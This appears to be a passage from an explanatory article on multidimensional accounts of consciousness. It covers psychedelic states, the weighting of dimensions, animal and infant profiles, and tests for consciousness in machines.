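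Other dimensions may also change direction. Low doses can make people think about themselves more than usual, while medium to high doses can temporarily stop such thoughts. A high dose of DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic, may first cause strong bodily sensations that then vanish abruptly, so a person's awareness of the body can rise and fall within a few minutes. Mood, surroundings and personality also make a difference.

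Someone who measures the level of consciousness by signal diversity can count the states these drugs produce as one, because all the drugs raise signal diversity. A multidimensional account can distinguish the states, which Fortier-Davy and Millière considered a strength of Bayne and Carter's approach.

The argument against a single ranking needs gains and losses in the same state. If the gains came from small doses and the losses from large ones, the findings would concern two different states, one perhaps above wakefulness and the other below it. The timing study avoids this problem because its gains and losses appeared in the same people on the same dose. A review that pools results from many doses and different times after taking the drug cannot rule out that the gains and losses came from different states.

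### Combining the scores

Fortier-Davy and Millière also noticed that Bayne and Carter's argument assumes, without saying so, that one state is higher than another only if it scores higher on every dimension. Schools and doctors often rank cases without requiring this, so a pupil can come top of the class without coming top in every subject.

The invented scores below show how much depends on this assumption. The last column weights them as in the earlier example of dreaming and sedation, with *w* for perception and 1 − *w* for cognition.

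| State | Perception | Cognition | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wakefulness | 5 | 8 | 8 − 3*w* |
| Psychedelic state | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4*w* |
| Light sedation | 3 | 5 | 5 − 2*w* |

Wakefulness again ranks above sedation whatever the weight, but wakefulness and the psychedelic state each score higher on one dimension, so their order depends on *w*. With equal weights, wakefulness scores 6.5 and the psychedelic state 6. The psychedelic state ranks above wakefulness when 4 + 4*w* exceeds 8 − 3*w*, which happens when *w* is greater than 4/7. It ranks below sedation when *w* is less than 1/6.

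The weight at which the psychedelic state overtakes wakefulness also depends on the units. If perception were scored out of 100, making the scores 50, 80 and 30, that weight would be 2/17, although nobody's experience would have changed. A weight is therefore meaningful only if the units are also justified.

Fortier-Davy and Millière thought that Bayne and Carter faced a problem whether or not the dimensions can be compared. If they cannot, scoring higher on every dimension would not make a state a higher state of consciousness. Alice may be richer and taller than Bob and have higher blood pressure, but this does not put her above him on some overall scale. If the dimensions can be compared, we could weigh perception against cognition, and consciousness would have degrees after all. We can perhaps compare happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning in this way when we judge how well someone's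 life is going. If Alice is much happier and mentally healthier than Bob but finds life slightly less meaningful, we may still say that she is better off.

This is a good challenge, but it overlooks cases in which one state is ahead on every dimension. Wealth, height and blood pressure do not combine into an overall ranking because they are not aspects of one thing. Happiness, mental health and meaning are all aspects of well-being, so if Alice were ahead of Bob in all three, we could call her better off without knowing how much happiness makes up for how much meaning. Bayne and Carter can therefore call a state higher if it is ahead on every dimension, without weighing the dimensions against each other, provided that they really are dimensions of consciousness.

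Comparisons between states may also be only rough. If every weight for perception between 0.4 and 0.7 were reasonable, wakefulness would still rank above sedation, but the psychedelic state would have no definite place relative to wakefulness. If only weights between 0.3 and 0.5 were reasonable, wakefulness would rank above both sedation and the psychedelic state. Defenders of the level view therefore need to justify a narrow range of weights, and its critics a wide one.

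It is not obvious where such a reason could come from. IIT would supply a single number without any weighing, but only to those who accept the theory. Doctors could choose the weights that best predict recovery from coma, but a useful forecast would not by itself show that patients with better prospects are more conscious now. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Lee argued that the best-known objections to the idea of being more or less conscious fail. If Lee is right, the comparison makes sense, but it still needs a criterion for cases where perception and cognition point in opposite directions.

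Bayne can avoid the problem by returning to the 2016 argument that being conscious does not come in degrees. Fortier-Davy and Millière compared being conscious to being a dog, since no combination of speed and furriness makes one animal more of a dog than another. If being conscious is similar in this respect, no weighted total could be a degree of consciousness.

But the psilocybin experiments then add nothing to the case against the level view, which would have failed without them. Fortier-Davy and Millière read the 2018 argument as a second argument for people whom the 2016 one leaves unconvinced. Those people already think that consciousness might have degrees, so they can reasonably ask why the scores should not be added up.

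### Higher on every dimension

Bayne and Carter were criticizing the practice of ranking conscious states as higher or lower, which many readers missed. In the 2020 interview by Carter and Preller, Carter recalled that the paper had angered a number of people, some of whom had concluded that if the psychedelic state is not higher than wakefulness, it must be lower. Carter said that they had not intended to imply this, and that whether psychedelics lead to higher states is the wrong question.

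Katrin Preller then asked whether any state could be higher on all dimensions. Carter would once have assumed so but had come to doubt it. Many everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or cooking a meal, require people to combine what they perceive with what they remember, and more varied sensations would not obviously help. For example, people usually turn music down when they need to concentrate. Carter suspected a "push and pull" between the brain's resources, so that a gain in one respect brings a loss in another.

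Gallimore's model contains a similar trade-off, between the range of states open to the brain and the information that each part specifies. If such a trade-off holds generally, it explains the mixed results well. It also makes Bayne and Carter's denial of a higher state less surprising, because no drug could then produce a state that is higher in the sense of improving everything at once. The finding about LSD and psilocybin would be an instance of a general limit on brains.

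The everyday examples do not show that the limit is strict. Someone who has slept well seems to see and think better than someone who has not, so perception and thinking can improve together, at least up to a point. Carter's suspicion is about what happens beyond ordinary alertness, where there is little evidence except what comes from the drugs.

### Which dimensions count

We have so far taken the list of dimensions for granted, but a longer list makes it less likely that two states can be ranked. If two states have random, unrelated scores, the chance that one of them scores higher than the other on every dimension is one half with two dimensions, one quarter with three, and 1 in 512 with ten. Real dimensions are related, so the true figures would be higher, but anyone who adds enough dimensions can make almost any two states impossible to rank. We can therefore learn something about consciousness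 from a failed ranking only if there was a good reason to include each dimension.

Fortier-Davy and Millière asked what that reason should be. They suggested adding a dimension for the sense of reality, meaning how real an experience seems to the person having it. This could help distinguish LSD and psilocybin from anticholinergic drugs, which also cause hallucinations but act on a different chemical system in the brain. They wondered whether the number of dimensions depends only on how finely a researcher wants to sort states, or whether consciousness has natural divisions that a correct list would follow.

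They also questioned the assumption that every dimension runs from less to more. Some differences between global states may be like those between blood types, which don't form a scale. Words such as "enhanced" and "impaired" make sense for memory, where a test provides a baseline, but less sense for a change in how someone experiences space or the self.

Bayne's advice to start from clear cases of different global states is reasonable but risks circularity. A theorist who already counts the psychedelic state as a distinct global state will look for dimensions that separate it from the others, and will probably find some.

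Some researchers have since tried to choose dimensions more systematically, by looking for core features that recur across many kinds of altered states. They use these features as the axes of a common space, where they place both drug and non-drug methods of altering consciousness. This reduces the risk of circular reasoning, because no single state determines the list, and it could help clinicians compare treatments by the experiences they produce. But the axes describe only what altered experiences are like. To test Bayne and Carter's claim, the space would also need axes for memory, attention and reasoning, where psilocybin causes its clearest losses.

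## Comparing animals, infants and machines, 2016 to 2026

People who rank states of consciousness often rank creatures too, putting adult humans above infants and other animals. *Three Levels of Consciousness*, a review of research on animals and children, treats consciousness as a matter of degree, with a creature's level depending on four abilities: recognising itself in a mirror, working out what others think, mentally travelling to the past or future, and keeping in mind a situation other than the present one. In *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, Boly, Seth and colleagues (2013) wrote that a higher level of consciousness typically comes with a wider range of conscious contents.

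In their 2016 paper, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen disputed the ranking of creatures by level of consciousness. Dogs can smell things that we cannot, and young children can use single senses in ways that adults cannot, perhaps because adults combine their senses more automatically. So even if a creature's level of consciousness were just the range of contents it can experience, a dog and its owner would each have contents that the other lacks, and to rank them we would have to decide how much each kind of content counts.

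### The creature's own baseline

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also judged a creature's global state against what it can ordinarily do. An alert mouse is not in a reduced state just because it cannot report its experiences, since no mouse can. A person having an absence seizure, a brief epileptic lapse in which they stare and stop responding, is in a reduced state, because they cannot report their experiences but could a minute earlier.

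The framework first compares different states of the same creature. A drowsy mouse is in a reduced state compared with the same mouse when alert, as is a sedated woman compared with herself before sedation. Facts about drowsiness and sedation do not settle whether the alert mouse is less conscious than the alert woman. A heavily sedated human has temporarily lost abilities that a mouse never had, so a mouse should not be thought of as similar to a sedated human.

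McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, turned this way of judging states into a definition. A global state determines which of a creature's capacities for consciousness are available at the moment, just as McKilliam can bake cookies, but not while asleep. These capacities concern what the creature can experience and how clearly, which other mental systems can use those experiences, and how far the creature can direct its attention. McKilliam compares creatures to washing machines. The spin cycle is a state of the machine, which is the same machine whether it is spinning or silent.

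These capacities are not themselves experiences. Being able to feel pain, for example, does not itself hurt. Someone who dreams that they have woken up may even have the same experience as someone who really has, despite being in a different global state.

A creature may be unable to speak for several reasons. An infant has not yet learned a language, most animals cannot learn one, and an anaesthetised adult knows one but temporarily cannot use it. Only the adult's silence is due to a global state of consciousness. A test that records whether the subject answers would still give all three the same score.

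Alert infants and alert adults have very different capacities, so McKilliam suggests that alert wakefulness may be best understood as having the full range of one's own capacities available. Disorders of consciousness, by contrast, tend to have fixed definitions that apply to everyone. The choice between an individual and a fixed standard matters for a person born with severe brain damage, who has lost no capacities but lacks many that healthy people have.

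Whether we count a creature's available capacities or measure what share of its capacities is available also affects how we rank creatures. McKilliam allows that, roughly, the more of these capacities a creature has, the more conscious it is, though not in the sense of having more of a point of view. If an infant has 10 capacities, all available, and a drowsy adult has 30, of which 15 are available, the adult has more available capacities but the infant has a larger share. If we go by shares, every alert creature scores 100%, so alert infants cannot rank below adults. If we go by the count, they can, but we then have to give every capacity equal weight, which brings back the weighting problem.

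Drawing on a suggestion from Bayne, McKilliam counts a capacity only if one cannot specify it without mentioning consciousness. Breathing doesn't count, although we need it to stay conscious. The capacity to see colours consciously counts, but the capacity to guess a colour correctly more often than chance does not. The rule partly answers Páleník's complaint that nobody can tell dimensions of consciousness from other mental differences. It is less helpful with a mouse, because an experimenter can show that the mouse distinguishes two patterns but needs a further argument to show that it sees them consciously.

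### Five dimensions for animals

In 2020 Birch, Schnell and Clayton, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, took the further step of comparing species. They reasoned that if the overall conscious states of brain-injured people vary in several ways, those of healthy animals of different species probably vary even more. They thought that it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. Instead of a ranking, they proposed giving each species a profile on five dimensions:

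- Perceptual richness is how finely an animal consciously perceives things through a particular sense. There is no total across the senses. Elephants, for instance, probably have a much richer experience of smell than we do but see in less detail.
- Evaluative richness is how many things affect an animal's good and bad feelings at once, and how sensitive those feelings are to small changes.
- Integration at a time is how far an animal's experiences belong to a single perspective.
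- Integration across time covers both the smooth flow of experience from moment to moment and the ability to relive the past or imagine the future.
- Self-consciousness ranges from telling one's own body apart from the world to being aware of oneself as the subject of one's experiences.

The 2016 paper has two families of dimensions, gating and functional capacities, which describe how a state limits a creature. Birch and colleagues instead chose dimensions that describe what a healthy member of a species is normally like. They included feeling and selfhood because animals may differ greatly in both.

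In one experiment on evaluative richness, rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. They put up with lower temperatures when the solution was sweeter, so they must have been weighing taste against temperature on some common scale. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs. As of 2020, nobody had compared how sophisticated these trade-offs are in different species, and scoring the species would require that comparison.

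Birds are an interesting test case for integration at a time because they have nothing like the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's cortex. Experimenters taught pigeons to respond to something they saw with one eye, then showed it to the other eye. Pigeons can pass this test when the object is in the lower front part of the visual field, which they use for pecking. When it is higher up or off to the side, nearly all fail, and nobody knows why a few succeed.

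If pigeons can share information between the eyes in one part of the visual field but not in another, a single score for unity is rather crude. A failure to share information also doesn't show that the pigeon has two points of view, because the information may not reach the part of the brain that controls the response.

We may not be able to rank species even on a single dimension. Birch and colleagues divide the richness of vision into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A species that is ahead on all three has richer vision overall. But if one species sees more at once and another sees finer detail, we may have to compare them on each component separately. Those components could presumably be divided further, and Birch and colleagues admit that no list would be long enough to capture every interesting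 difference. They chose their five dimensions for practical reasons, as headings for research.

They drew sample profiles for elephants, the crow family, and octopuses and their relatives, with scores from 0 to 5, but described these as conjectures. So far the profiles are more useful for showing what researchers would have to measure than how the animals differ.

### Capacities that grow and fade

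In *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, Hansen (2024) objected to McKilliam's washing machine comparison. The objection was roughly that a washing machine has its programs from the start, whereas an animal's capacities emerge, change and eventually decline. Hansen therefore proposed drawing a profile for each stage of a creature's life and putting the profiles in order to show how consciousness develops.

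The main example is the butterfly. A caterpillar has simple eyes that detect little more than light and dark, while the adult's compound eyes distinguish colours, shapes and movement. The insect rebuilds much of its nervous system inside the chrysalis, although adult moths can keep memories they formed as larvae. Hansen drew the chrysalis stage as a single dot, assuming that the insect is not conscious then. The scores are invented, and Hansen does not claim that butterflies are conscious at any stage.

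With real measurements, researchers could compare how much and how quickly each species changes over its life. A Greenland shark might change much less than a butterfly. Researchers could also see which dimensions rise and fall together. If unity and integration across time always developed together in humans, for instance, a species with only one of them would show that it can exist without the other.

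Hansen's criticism adds to McKilliam's account more than it refutes it. McKilliam set aside abilities a creature has not yet learned, because the aim was to explain states such as sleep and sedation. An infant's range of possible experience changes both when it falls asleep and as it grows up, but only falling asleep changes its global state in McKilliam's sense.

Children improve in many ways as they develop. Hansen suggests, for example, that a young child may integrate even the past few months poorly, whereas an adult can integrate decades. But if Bayne, Hohwy and Owen are right about the single senses, children also lose something, so a series of profiles from infancy to adulthood would not simply show a rise in level. Hansen also warns against treating the adult as the standard for a whole species, since some butterflies spend most of their lives as caterpillars.

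### When perception and cognition separate

In experiments, people on psilocybin reported more vivid perception and imagery while their attention, memory and timing got worse. If perception and cognition can change in opposite directions within one person, neither is a safe guide to the other when we compare species. This is an inference from the findings, not one of Bayne and Carter's results. A jay that stores food for the next day may not see more vividly than a hen, and an eagle's sharp sight is little evidence of how well it reasons about what it sees.

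This is a practical problem because animals cannot rate how vivid their experiences are, so experimenters have to rely on tasks. Birch and colleagues recommend, among other tasks, trace conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone and, perhaps a second later, feels a puff of air in the eye. There is evidence that people learn to connect the two only if they are conscious of both and of their order. Learning the connection is therefore some evidence that an animal perceives consciously, but an animal that fails to learn it may still perceive the tone vividly and simply be bad at learning.

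Researchers who gave psilocin to rats could show that the rats became less accurate, but they could not ask them whether anything looked brighter or more intense. If researchers had tested people on psilocybin in the same way, they would have found the impairments but missed the gains that people report.

The inference is limited because the evidence for gains in people comes mostly from questionnaires, and because a drug that separates two abilities in one brain does not show how often evolution has separated them. Species with richer perception might still tend to have better memories, but researchers would have to measure both to find out.

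### Machines

Researchers studying machine consciousness face the same gap between what a system can do and what, if anything, it experiences. In 2017 Dehaene and colleagues considered whether machines could make information available throughout the system and monitor their own performance. Carter, Hohwy and five others replied in a letter the following year that neither ability is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. They wanted to know whether machines consciously see colours or feel emotions.

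In the 2020 interview by Carter and Preller, Carter had no good answer when asked what would count as a successful demonstration of artificial intelligence. She suggested working out which capacities we would expect to find, which of them existing systems already have, and which we care about most. The capacities we care about most may be fairly simple. Carter remarked that people often regard free will as uniquely human, but that some AI systems could already set their own goals.

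In the 2019 interview he co-authored, Bayne predicted that detecting consciousness in machines and animals would become a major issue over the next decade. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues considered how to do it. They distinguished whether it feels like anything to be a system from what it feels like. Some tests could help answer the first question while providing almost no information about the second.

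They also argued that a test may work well for one kind of system and badly for another. Their example is following a command, such as an instruction to imagine playing tennis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of conscious patients pass this test and 1% of unconscious patients appear to. Passing then multiplies the odds that a patient is conscious by 60. Failing is weaker evidence and multiplies the odds by about 0.4, because a conscious patient may not have heard or understood the instruction. Now suppose that engineers build a program to follow instructions, and that it would pass 99% of the time whether or not it was conscious. Passing would not change the odds that the program is conscious.

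Bayne, Seth and colleagues proposed first comparing different tests for consciousness in healthy adults, who can report their experiences. Researchers would then extend the tests to similar groups, such as sleeping people, brain-injured patients and infants, before trying them on less familiar systems. Results at each stage could change their confidence in the tests, including for healthy adults.

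Which groups are nearest to human adults depends on which similarities we count. A newborn is closer than an octopus by descent, but an adult octopus might be closer by some measure of cognitive ability. Deciding the order in which to extend the tests therefore raises a smaller version of the problem with levels. Bayne, Seth and colleagues are still confident that AI systems are further from us than any of these human groups or our close animal relatives, and they hope that research will show which similarities matter.

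A profile of dimensions describes how a system is conscious but does not show that it is, so it cannot replace such tests. Hansen could draw profiles for a butterfly without deciding whether butterflies have experiences, and an engineer could do the same for a machine. A security camera may tell two shades of grey apart better than a person can, but it has rich perceptual experience only if it consciously sees them.
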